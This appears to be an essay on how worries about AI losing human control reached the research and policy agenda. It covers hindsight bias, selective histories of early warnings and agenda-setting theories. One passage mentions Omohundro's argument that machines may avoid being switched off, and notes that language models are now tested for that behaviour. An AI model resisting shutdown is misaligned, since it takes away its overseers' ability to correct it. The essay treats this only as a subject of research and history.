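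Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they gave human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. They suggested setting the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward the same measure a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. If a model gives the words that actually follow an average probability p (a geometric average, so that one bad miss counts heavily), its perplexity is 1/p. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words, and lower is better. Constantin points out that the proposal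 leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check it, and what would happen to a company that broke it.

Anthropic's delay covered one model at one company, a much narrower step than the biologists' pause of 1974, which a whole field had observed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had objected in September that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and that industry should not be trusted to police itself. Anthropic did lose time through the delay, which came less than two weeks after it first sold shares to the public. This is some evidence against the sceptical reading that a leader who asks for a slower race is protecting his lead.

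### Which change came first

An organised community formed in 2000, before the other changes, but this order does not show that it caused them. Several conditions that might have drawn attention to the warnings appeared once before deep learning and again after it, so their effects can be compared.

| Condition | Before 2012 | After 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Prestigious insider | Joy, 2000: publicity, but no research programme | Hinton, 2023: government testing institutes within months |
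| Research problem | Weld and Etzioni, 1994: little direct follow-up | "Concrete Problems", 2016: test environments the next year |
| Organised community | Singularity Institute, from 2000: AAAI panel sceptical in 2009 | Future of Life Institute, 2015: open letter with leading AI researchers |
| Money | Small private donations | About $7 million for 37 projects in 2015 |

Each condition had much more effect the second time, and the most obvious difference was that the machines worked. People who changed their minds often gave this as their reason. Selman cited perception, and Hinton cited how soon he now expected superhuman machines. Progress also brought new people into the field. Amodei had been a biologist and joined in 2014 because of the progress he saw, and two years later he helped write "Concrete Problems".

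The comparison can't isolate the effect of increased capability, because Hinton, unlike Joy, had helped invent the technology he warned about, and the sums of money were much larger after 2012. But the increase in capability also helps explain why rich donors took an interest.

The debate about automation and jobs also revived. In 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, and newspapers repeated the figure for years. Worry about controlling machines grew along with worry about jobs, which is further evidence against the idea that one crowds out the other.

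### The case for advocacy and money

There is a good deal to support the rival view that donors and campaigners moved the field more than evidence did. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, began funding the cause after reading Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, three years before the ImageNet result. Bostrom's book rested mainly on philosophical argument, and the first grants came before any AI system had escaped anyone's control. Charities organised both the Puerto Rico meeting and the 2023 statement. Even "Concrete Problems", which avoided talk of superintelligence, based much of its discussion of oversight on an informal essay by one of its authors, according to a footnote.

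*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) lends some indirect support. It argues that disputes over whether human-level AI would transform society are mainly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes history rather than about the technology itself. If so, a new program cannot settle them, and a well-funded group with a clear story may have an advantage.

The decade before 2012 is hard to explain on this view. Advocates already had institutes, donors and most of their arguments, yet the AAAI panel reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion and remained unconcerned. Selman noticed the change in his colleagues about five years after that panel, probably before the first large grants could have influenced them. Advocacy had been enough to get the panel convened, since its members were responding partly to public anxiety, but it had not persuaded them.

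Advocates probably had more influence over which danger people noticed. Better machines could have led researchers to study only privacy, self-driving car crashes or lost jobs, and the open-ended survey suggests that most of them still think of such problems first. In 2015 the community had a theory of how machines might escape control, people who had worked on it for years, and donors willing to fund more work.

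## Hindsight and the making of ignored prophets

Once the danger of thinking machines had attracted donors and institutes, people began to say that Turing, Wiener and Good had seen what was coming and that nobody had listened. That story is easier to believe now that machines have become so capable, but it is hard to say whether a sensible person in 1960 could have picked out their warnings from all the others.

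### Fischhoff's experiments

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as having been more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff studied it for his doctorate. In *Hindsight bias*, a later note on that work, he names Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor as a strong influence. The book showed how people blamed the American commander for missing signals that were buried in noise before the attack.

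Fischhoff's results appear in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. In the first experiment, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited them, while the older British commanders were used to fighting on plains. The students then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes.

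Fischhoff divided the students at random into five groups. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four also read a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had really happened, which was false for three of these groups. He asked everyone to judge from the information in the passage. The table gives the average answers of the English-speaking students, about twenty to a group.

| Outcome | Students who knew no ending | Students who believed this was the ending |
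|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran this design six times with four different events, which gave him 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who believed that an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than students who were told no outcome, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. False outcomes had this effect too, so the students cannot simply have been recognising the truth.

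The ending also changed which facts seemed important. According to the passage, British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who knew no ending rated the relevance of this fact at 4.28 on a seven-point scale. Those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who had read an ending to answer as they would have without it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third, students guessed the answers of other students who knew no ending, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. A historian trying to work out how Wiener's warning looked to an engineer in 1960 has much the same task.

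Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and found an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found a difference of only 0.12. The other may come from the same data, because the sentence FORRT quotes from it is almost identical to one in Seda's abstract. Hindsight bias in general has more support. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that researchers have found it in many experiments and real settings. He adds that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, although helping them reconstruct the earlier point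 of view might.

Hindsight has changed which facts seem relevant in the history of AI. In 1964 Arthur Samuel dismissed the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain, although Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron already learned by adjusting its connections. Today the Perceptron looks like the most important fact available to Samuel. A historian writing in 1985, when companies were spending heavily on expert systems, could have left it out and few readers would have objected.

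Hindsight is also less complete here than it was for Fischhoff's students, who thought they knew who had won. Machines have become very capable and some have misbehaved, but none has permanently taken control from people, and critics doubt that any will. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, objects that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". The industry may well spread the story but did not invent it, since Turing and Wiener were writing before the industry existed. His objection about predictions is stronger. The success of AI confirms only the forecast that capable machines would come, but people easily treat it as confirming the separate claim that such machines would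 escape control.

### Which warnings people remember

Even someone with no hindsight bias could misjudge the early warnings, because histories do not preserve a fair sample. An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be.

Suppose that over a century people issue 1,000 vivid warnings about new technology, and 5% of them, or 50, prove right. Historians mention all 50, because a warning that came true makes a good story, but they mention only one in ten of the other 950, which is 95. Readers of these histories will see 145 warnings, of which about 34% were right, so warnings will seem almost seven times as reliable as they were.

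In general, if p is the share of warnings that prove right and r is the chance that historians mention a wrong one, then

share of remembered warnings that were right = p / (p + r(1 − p)).

If 5% of prophets were right and historians mention all of them, the share of prophets in the histories who were right depends on how many failures historians also mention. It is about 10% if they mention half of the failures and 84% if they mention one in a hundred. A reader's impression of the prophets can therefore depend more on how often historians mention failures than on anything the prophets did.

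Nobody can replace the invented 5% with a real figure. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to study the record of old long-range forecasts and found that many were too vague to score. Warnings that people heed are also hard to judge. The accidents biologists feared in 1974 never happened, as far as anyone knows, but this could be because the precautions worked or because the bacteria were harmless.

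Sceptics also select their examples. The introduction to Pinker in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* lists Pandora, Frankenstein, the population bomb, HAL, the Year 2000 bug and several other scares. A list that included all 950 failures from the example but only one in ten of the successes would make warnings look right about 0.5% of the time. The actual list omits carbon dioxide and includes several myths and films, which never predicted anything. It also includes the Year 2000 bug, although programmers spent years repairing software before 2000 arrived.

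Pinker recalls that in 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum told a class of graduate students, including him, not to work on speech recognition because its only conceivable use was government surveillance. Weizenbaum was wrong, since people now dictate messages to their phones. But one wrong prediction by a famous pessimist is not enough to estimate how often pessimists are right.

Comparisons with other sciences have a similar weakness. Warnings about asteroids, carbon dioxide and recombinant DNA left large archives because officials responded to them. Warnings that nobody heeded, about harms that never happened, left historians much less to find. A fairer study might take every warning about technology in the newspapers of a single year, say 1960, and trace who responded and what happened.

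### Where the list of precursors came from

Much of the usual list of ignored prophets comes from people who were already worried about AI and went looking for predecessors. Luke Muehlhauser posted his timeline of early ideas in March 2012, when he was executive director of the Singularity Institute. His stated rule was to cover new ideas, up to 1993, about AI as a possible catastrophe and to leave out works that only discuss whether AI is possible or when it will arrive. The rule suits a history of ideas, but it also removes failed forecasts. The timeline therefore credits Good with discovering the intelligence explosion but omits 1978, the date he once predicted for it.

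lukeprog was not trying to create heroes. He wrote that the ideas had developed gradually as they passed between many people, and he hoped that knowing this would reduce "unwarranted hero worship". But he was working backwards from a finished theory, and this affected what he found. He described a story from 1947 and a novel from 1977 in terms taken from a book by Nick Bostrom that had not yet come out. He also gave John von Neumann an entry for lectures of 1948 and 1949 on how an automaton might build another one more complex than itself. Von Neumann was comparing machines with living things that reproduce and evolve, and the quoted passages contain no warning.

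The timeline's most surprising omission is Wiener, who published warnings for more than a decade and got a fuller hearing than Turing or Good. He appears only in the comments, in a 1974 passage about his "slave paradox". His reputation as a prophet may have become secure only later. Pinker's essay belongs to a volume that took *The Human Use of Human Beings* as its starting point, and Pinker remarks that several other contributors treated Wiener's book as prescient.

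A reader called Dmytry complained that the timeline was "a cherry picked set" because it left out all the clever people who doubted the danger. lukeprog asked who had criticised the idea before 1993. Dmytry answered that nobody bothers to criticise an idea until somebody promotes it. Neither mentioned Samuel's refutation of Wiener, published in *Science* in 1960. Listing the warnings without the replies makes the early ones seem more ignored than they were.

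One reader guessed that the timeline might be useful for showing casual visitors that such publications went back many decades. Another, commenting on a companion history, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, asked that it describe Vernor Vinge as a professor of computer science as well as a novelist, because people often dismissed the danger as science fiction. Vinge did teach computer science, so the description was accurate. Others thought the piece treated living writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky like figures in a school history book.

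The list then spread to other accounts. LessWrong's *History of AI risk thought*, a wiki article that openly summarizes Muehlhauser's series, begins, like the timeline, with Samuel Butler in 1863. A later book chapter, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, starts with *Frankenstein*, Isaac Asimov and Butler. Readers who find the same forerunners in several accounts may think the accounts agree independently, though at least one summarizes another.

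Collections of forecasts have the same problem. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found that about 70% of the predictions in one widely used collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. He was also careful about his own hindsight. He guessed he would have found Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI persuasive in the 1960s, but said he could not be confident.

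### What the lists leave out

Newspapers were warning of human extinction before Turing gave his talks. In October 1946 Viscount Mountbatten announced a "revolution of the mind" in a speech reported around the world. According to Oxford University Press, journalists in the following years wrote that people might become "degenerate serfs" or die out as "victims of their own brain products". Enthusiasts made equally extravagant claims. Maurice Wilkes, who built the EDSAC computer at Cambridge, suggested that it might solve philosophical problems too hard for the human mind. Those journalists are not remembered as prophets, but their articles may have affected how people heard Turing. By 1951 an educated listener had read several years of such claims about machines that could barely play chess, and may have taken his warning as more of the same.

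More sober forecasts are missing too. Muehlhauser quotes a 1960 paper by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who two years later took charge of computing research at ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Until then, he expected a partnership in which people set the goals and computers did the routine work, and he said this stage might last ten years or five hundred. An official who trusted Licklider could reasonably believe that people would stay in charge for at least two decades.

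Selective quotation can also remove a writer's tone. In lukeprog's quotation from Turing, machines "outstrip our feeble powers" and then, after an ellipsis, "take control". The ellipsis replaces a sentence in which Turing wrote that there "would be no question of the machines dying" and that they could talk to each other "to sharpen their wits". The quotation also ends just before he mentions Butler's satire *Erewhon*. Oxford University Press treats both the missing sentence and the mention of *Erewhon* as mockery. The missing sentence could equally be a step in the argument, since machines that never die and can share what they learn might improve quickly, and Turing's next sentence, about machines taking control, contains the word "therefore". Readers who see only the shortened version cannot know that his tone is open to dispute.

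Turing certainly joked about thinking machines elsewhere. He told the press that a sonnet written by a machine "will be better appreciated by another machine". In 1952 he said it would be at least 100 years before a computer passed his test for thinking. The Oxford University Press post, from around the beginning of 2018, said that progress since then gave no reason to doubt him. Within about seven years, language models could pass for people in short typed conversations. The post had judged Turing's caution by events up to that point, just as his admirers judge his alarm, so later events changed the result.

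In 1966, anyone who checked Wiener's forecasts would have found that he had clearly been wrong about jobs and that nothing had yet confirmed his fears about control. Later writers who quote only the passages on control make him look more reliable than his contemporaries had reason to think.

The story of ignored prophets also depends on the idea that the rest of the field never considered the risks. In the 1970s version, Weizenbaum is a lone heretic among indifferent colleagues. Powell corrects this with the record of the Villa Serbelloni meeting, held four years before Weizenbaum's book. The researchers there were more thoughtful than the story suggests, but they are also harder to excuse because they could not claim ignorance.

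### Was it reasonable to ignore the warnings in 1960?

A fair answer has to rely on what people knew then, because hindsight can mislead in both directions. The sceptics of 1960 look foolish now that we know how capable machines became, and the neglect looks harmless because no catastrophe followed. The second mistake is what psychologists call outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result. If Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky had been right about when thinking machines would arrive, nobody would have been ready for them.

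Serious research in 1960 would arguably have been wasted, because nobody knew what sort of machine would need controlling. The leading programs at the time followed rules that people had written. Safeguards for them would probably have looked like Weld and Etzioni's 1994 scheme, which needs a list of each action's effects, but a large neural network contains no such list.

Waiting also had financial advantages. A foundation that set aside money in 1960 and earned 5% a year after inflation would have had almost fifteen times as much to spend by 2015, when researchers knew far better what to study. And a scientist who feared for human survival in 1960 could instead work on the threat from nuclear weapons, which already existed.

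The Singularity Institute provides a rough test, since it worked on the problem for twelve years before deep learning became the dominant approach. Between 2005 and 2007 Yudkowsky and a few colleagues studied idealised reasoning machines and the logical limits on how a system can reason about itself. They published almost none of this work, partly because they feared speeding up AI, and it has had little visible influence on how companies train neural networks. More general ideas from the same period lasted better. Steve Omohundro's argument about machines that avoid being switched off does not depend on how the machine works, and researchers now test language models for that behaviour.

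Early work on general questions might therefore have kept its value. A theory of what happens when an agent pursues an incomplete objective doesn't depend on particular hardware, and neither does a record of automatic systems that followed their instructions and harmed their owners. Program verification shows how long such early work can remain useful. Forty years after C. A. R. Hoare published his logic, Australian researchers used methods descended from it to prove that seL4, the core of an operating system, met its specification.

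Habits of caution might have lasted too. The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 were already used to discussing laboratory hazards, but AI researchers had no comparable practice. A custom of reporting surprising behaviour, or of asking what a program's objective left out, would have taken little effort and applied to any later kind of machine. But there is no way to know whether the custom would have survived a decade in which nothing dangerous happened.

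Good argued for preparing early in the 1970 paper that lukeprog quotes. He wrote that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, the effects would be so enormous that it was "not too early to entertain the possibility". This argument alone justifies too much, because anyone can claim that an unlikely danger would have enormous effects. It works best for cheap measures. If only 5% of vivid warnings are right, as in the invented example, a government that investigates all of them will waste its money on nineteen out of twenty. At $100,000 an inquiry, it would spend $2 million for each warning that proved right, which is a bargain if the inquiry does anything to prevent a catastrophe. At $100 million an inquiry, it would spend $2 billion, and it would need much stronger evidence before it began.

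Postponing the question would also have been easier to defend if someone had monitored the field, but nobody set money aside for later or decided what sort of progress should reopen the discussion.

It was reasonable in 1960 not to start a large research programme, which Wiener had not asked for, but much less reasonable for people who expected human-level machines within twenty years to do nothing at all. Inaction also became harder to excuse with time. In 1960 a sceptic could say that hardly any specialists shared Wiener's worry, but that was no longer true after Michie published his survey in 1973. By then, holding a yearly session at an AI conference would have taken almost no effort.

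## Theories of how a risk gets onto the agenda

Nobody arranged a yearly session on control in the 1970s, and no government asked for one. Political scientists and sociologists have studied how some problems and not others come to occupy officials, funders and the press, a process they call agenda-setting. Four of their theories, published between 1984 and 2005, are useful here because they were developed to explain other subjects, such as health care, whaling and new academic fields. We can therefore test them by checking whether they also explain why AI researchers ignored Wiener's warning.

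### Three streams and a window

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on interviews with more than 240 people involved in American policy, mainly on health and transport, and concluded that officials seldom identify a problem, compare solutions and choose the best one. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that he pictured policymaking as three separate streams: problems, policies and politics. A bad situation becomes a problem when officials think they should do something about it, often because a published statistic has worsened or a disaster has made the news. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and discard those that look unworkable or too expensive. The politics stream consists of elections, pressure groups and the public mood. Occasionally a window opens in which the three streams can meet, and a "policy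 entrepreneur" can attach a proposal to the problem.

Policy entrepreneurs usually have a proposal ready before officials turn to the problem. Kingdon wrote that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that entrepreneurs have to prepare early because officials' attention often jumps to another subject before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, and most windows of opportunity close unused.

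The debate about automation in 1964–66 fits this account well. The government published the unemployment rate every month, the unions wanted action, and President Johnson faced an election in November 1964. Policies were ready too. The government had created public jobs in the 1930s and had been paying for retraining since 1962, and the economist Milton Friedman had proposed a form of guaranteed income that same year. The problem of controlling thinking machines had no statistic to track, no organised group demanding action, and no proposal that an official could have turned into a bill.

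The national commission would probably have studied jobs and ignored control even if someone had proposed a policy for control. In Kingdon's theory, problems and politics open windows for action, and the available policies affect what gets through. In 1964 no official was worried about machines' objectives, so nobody would have adopted even an excellent plan for inspecting them. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) points out that getting a policy adopted is a further difficulty once an issue is on the agenda. By the time the commission recommended public service jobs, unemployment had fallen. Congress did not create even a smaller, temporary programme of that kind until 1971, when the rate was back up to around 6%.

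A ready proposal might have mattered more in November 1979, when data from an exercise got into the live system at the North American air defence headquarters and its computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack. A faulty chip caused more false alarms the following June. Congress investigated, and the military's engineers had remedies to offer, including a separate site for running tests. The false alarms were malfunctions, not cases of a machine pursuing the wrong objective. But Kingdon's entrepreneurs often attach a favourite proposal to a problem that it fits only loosely, so someone could still have used the alarms to promote research on controlling intelligent machines, though there is no sign that anyone did. Even Good, who had set 1980 as his target date for a discussion of safeguards, had no plan ready.

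Several recent studies apply Kingdon's ideas to AI. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window* examined 63 AI policy documents that the US government produced between 2016 and 2020, and found far fewer indicators or events pointing to social and ethical dangers than to economic and geopolitical ones. After ChatGPT's release, attention was no longer the main obstacle. Cheung's *Generative AI, generating crisis* (2025) found that the British government changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and to talk of a threat to humanity. By then advocates had proposals ready, but Leicht's *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) judged that the policy window had been "too small for the ambitions thrown at it".

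### Experts whom officials consult

Officials in 1964 already knew roughly what unemployment was, but officials facing an unfamiliar technical danger first need somebody to explain it. Haas (1992) argued in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, that governments then often rely on an "epistemic community", which he defined as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim.

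A group needs all four to count as an epistemic community. Economists share methods but disagree about aims, so they are only a profession. Haas thought, however, that a school of economists, such as the followers of Keynes, might qualify. A lobby shares an aim but may well go on lobbying whatever the evidence, whereas members of an epistemic community, Haas wrote, "would withdraw from the policy debate" if new facts undermined their causal beliefs.

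Such experts get their chance when a crisis or a failed policy shows officials that they do not understand a subject. The officials ask for advice, and the experts' explanation of cause and effect determines which options look sensible. If the experts then take posts in ministries and international organisations, their influence can outlast the crisis.

The ten men at Villa Serbelloni in 1972 did not fully meet Haas's definition of an epistemic community. They had recognised expertise and shared some beliefs about how people might lose control of complex systems. But they had no agreed way to check those beliefs, and the only policy in the conclusion they signed was to give the field more time. Computer scientists in general agreed even less, since about half of those who answered Michie's question on machine takeover thought the risk was negligible.

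Governments sought expert advice on AI at least twice in those years, from Pierce's committee and from Lighthill, but they asked whether the research was worth paying for, not about its dangers. No minister had to decide anything about controlling intelligent machines, so none had a reason to feel uncertain about it.

Experts can organise around a danger that has never happened. Adler (1992) studied the Americans who developed the idea of nuclear arms control. Like Good, they were reasoning about something nobody had seen, since no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war. Yet their ideas became the basis for American negotiations with the Soviet Union and the starting point for the treaty limiting missile defences, which the two countries signed the month before Michie's group met. Adler adds that these experts were really several factions with some common ground against their rivals,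 so a group can influence policy without complete agreement. But the arms controllers had a large advantage over Good, because the missiles existed and both governments had to keep deciding how many more to build.

The events of 2023 fit Haas's theory less well. He would have expected the shock of ChatGPT to send officials to the experts, and it did. But leading AI researchers disagreed in public about whether the danger was real, and Britain and the United States set up testing institutes anyway. Haas accepted that politics tends to settle a question when experts split into factions. That may be what happened here, but it gives experts a smaller role than he meant his theory to give them.

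Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most later research looked narrowly at groups of scientists, usually one case at a time. A single case in which experts got the policy they wanted cannot show that they caused it. Haas had recommended comparing countries and periods with and without an active epistemic community. That comparison is hardly possible for machine intelligence before 2000, because no country seems to have had such a community.

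### Competition for attention

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk treated public attention as a scarce resource. A newspaper has only so many pages, a legislature can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation can make only so many grants. They called this limit a "carrying capacity". Problems compete for the available space, and each needs fresh drama to keep its place. Success in one arena helps in the others, since legislators read newspapers and reporters cover hearings.

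Hudson's *Celebrity status* quotes a summary of the resulting hierarchy, in which a few problems become celebrities, a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists keep them alive, and most remain on the margins. If so, it was normal for the early warnings about thinking machines to be neglected, and the question is why nobody kept them in the middle group, as a small number of astronomers did with warnings about asteroids.

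This theory weakens one argument against the idea that worry about jobs crowded out the question of control, which is that control did not gain attention when worry about automation faded after 1966. Hilgartner and Bosk would expect the most dramatic rival to take any free space, and by then the rivals included the Vietnam War, riots in American cities and pollution. Jobs could therefore have displaced control in 1964, and another issue could have done so in 1968.

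The film *2001* is harder to explain with Hilgartner and Bosk's theory. In 1968 it presented the warning more dramatically than Wiener ever had. If attention spreads from one arena to another, some of it should have reached legislators and foundations, but there is little sign that it did. Perhaps fiction has this effect only when something similar happens in the news, but the theory would need that condition added.

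Limited space also cannot explain the silence among AI researchers, because a field growing as fast as AI did in the 1970s could add a conference session without dropping another.

A recent test suggests that the public still responds more to warnings about jobs than to warnings about existential risk. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, 1,063 people responded to messages about different dangers from AI. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), the paper behind the test, advises campaigners to build support for regulation by talking about everyday harms. Wiener did much the same when he wrote to Reuther about unemployment in 1949, and the correspondence that followed was about labour. The test does not show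 crowding out, which would require that hearing about jobs makes people worry less about control.

### Movements inside science

A scientific field can take up a problem without waiting for the public or the government. Frickel and Gross (2005) proposed in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* that new fields grow much as social movements do, with people organising to win attention, posts and money for a programme that goes against their colleagues' expectations. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Frickel said it was largely a mistake to believe that the best new ideas drive science. He argued that ideas win when their "champions strategically organize support".

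Frickel and Gross thought that a movement is more likely to start when high-status people are unhappy with the main direction of their field. They thought it is more likely to succeed if it has resources such as grants and jobs, has places where members can regularly meet possible recruits, and presents its ideas in a way that suits its audience's concerns.

Most of the early critics had some of these advantages but did not use them to build a movement. Wiener had fame and a seminar, but he gave its attendees no programme of research on control. Good worked mainly among statisticians. Weizenbaum had status and a place at a leading university, but he mostly told colleagues what they should not do. Michie came closest, and his failure to reunite his group fits the theory well because he lacked both money and willing participants.

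In the early 1980s, researchers at Xerox's centre in Palo Alto and at nearby Stanford formed Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, largely because they feared that unreliable computers could start a nuclear war. Terry Winograd, who had written SHRDLU, was one of its leaders, and it opened chapters around the United States. Its members had status and plenty of places to recruit, but they concentrated on weapons, software reliability and, later, privacy. Frickel and Gross can help explain why the group grew, but not why people who knew AI so well chose those dangers and left out loss of control.

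### AI safety as a movement

The movement that eventually formed began in a way Frickel and Gross would have thought unlikely. Yudkowsky had no standing in AI when he started it, and eminent researchers joined in numbers only about fifteen years later. One exception does not refute Frickel and Gross, because their proposition is about likelihood. But here high-status researchers seem to have helped the movement win acceptance more than they helped start it.

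The founders also did without universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how they built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's habits but may also have deprived them of some of its strengths. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) identified four activities that hold the community together: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a student who joins a reading group on *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers on the community's forums in the evenings. Forums and student groups are the kind of recruiting places Frickel and Gross described, and Michie had nothing like them.

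The collapse of a major donor is a rough test of how much resources matter. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into the field through a fund that dissolved that November, when his company went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong" afterwards. Money might matter less than recruits, but other donors remained, and ChatGPT came out the same month and brought new attention.

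Ahmed and colleagues call AI safety an epistemic community, meaning one with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Haas's stricter definition also required a common policy aim, and people who work on AI safety disagree about whether companies should halt, slow down or build the machines carefully. The arms controllers whom Adler described as an epistemic community disagreed too, so the label may still loosely fit AI safety.

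Other studies have found the field insular. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, which deals mainly with present harms such as discrimination. If the two groups were the same size and people chose partners at random, about half would. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the work of Ahmed and colleagues to warn of a monoculture in which people rely heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers publish enough for outsiders to check their claims. Close ties help a movement recruit and survive, but they also make its members' agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

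*Whose Safety?* (2026) is more hostile and cites an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that connects the field's intellectual roots to eugenics. We can't judge from a field's origins whether machines may escape control. The paper also complains that AI companies designed their safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation. This complaint is more relevant to agenda-setting because it concerns who decides which dangers count.

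Some of the movement's builders have studied these theories. Muehlhauser was running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, when he interviewed Frickel and asked who might apply such research to practical problems. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a 2026 post by gabsherm, uses Kingdon's framework to plan how AI safety advocates should communicate when a crisis opens a policy window. If people succeed by following a theory, their success shows that following it can work, but it is weaker evidence of how movements grow when nobody has read the theory.

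### Why silence is weak evidence

The neglect of the early warnings is compatible with all four theories but supports them only slightly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that under one theory neglect was 100% certain because none of the conditions a warning needs was present. Under a rival theory, agenda-setting is a lottery in which 5% of warnings succeed, so the probability of neglect was 95%. Half a century of neglect then favours the first theory by only 100 to 95. A successful warning would be stronger evidence. If a warning that met the first theory's conditions had a 50% chance of success under that theory and still only 5% under the lottery, its success would favour the first theory by 10 to 1.

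The theories are also easy to fit to events afterwards. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, argues that Kingdon's concepts are popular because they are flexible enough for almost any context, and that most scholars apply them superficially. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) add that Kingdon left it unclear who acts in each stream. Wiener publicised a problem, suggested checking a machine's purpose in advance, and lobbied a union leader, so a historian could place him in any of Kingdon's three streams.

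Johnson's commission did not recommend a federal office to inspect the objectives of automatic machines, and no such office existed. If the commission had recommended one, historians could now explain that the *Times* headline of 1959 had made control a problem, that Wiener had supplied the policy, and that Johnson's enthusiasm for government programmes had supplied the politics. All of those facts are true, even though the outcome they would explain never happened.

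To be tested fairly, each theory needs an outcome that it rules out or makes unlikely.

| Theory | What it leads us to expect for machine intelligence, 1950–2000 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kingdon | No official action on control, even when computers make news | Governments often act with no proposal ready, or fail to act when a recognised problem, a workable policy and political support coincide |
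| Haas | No policy on control, because experts share neither causal beliefs nor an aim | Countries with an agreed network of experts respond to the same uncertainty no differently from countries without one |
| Hilgartner and Bosk | Brief attention after dramatic events, then decline as rivals appear | Problems keep their place in the press and legislatures for years without new drama, whatever else happens |
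| Frickel and Gross | Isolated critics and no lasting field | Among many attempts to start a field, those with eminent backers, money and recruits do no better than the rest |

These tests require many cases, including failures, so the early warnings alone are not enough. Frickel and Gross used some negative cases in their paper, and Frickel told Muehlhauser that he wanted to go further by coding movements across many disciplines and decades. He did not yet know how to find them all systematically, and failed attempts such as Michie's leave few traces.
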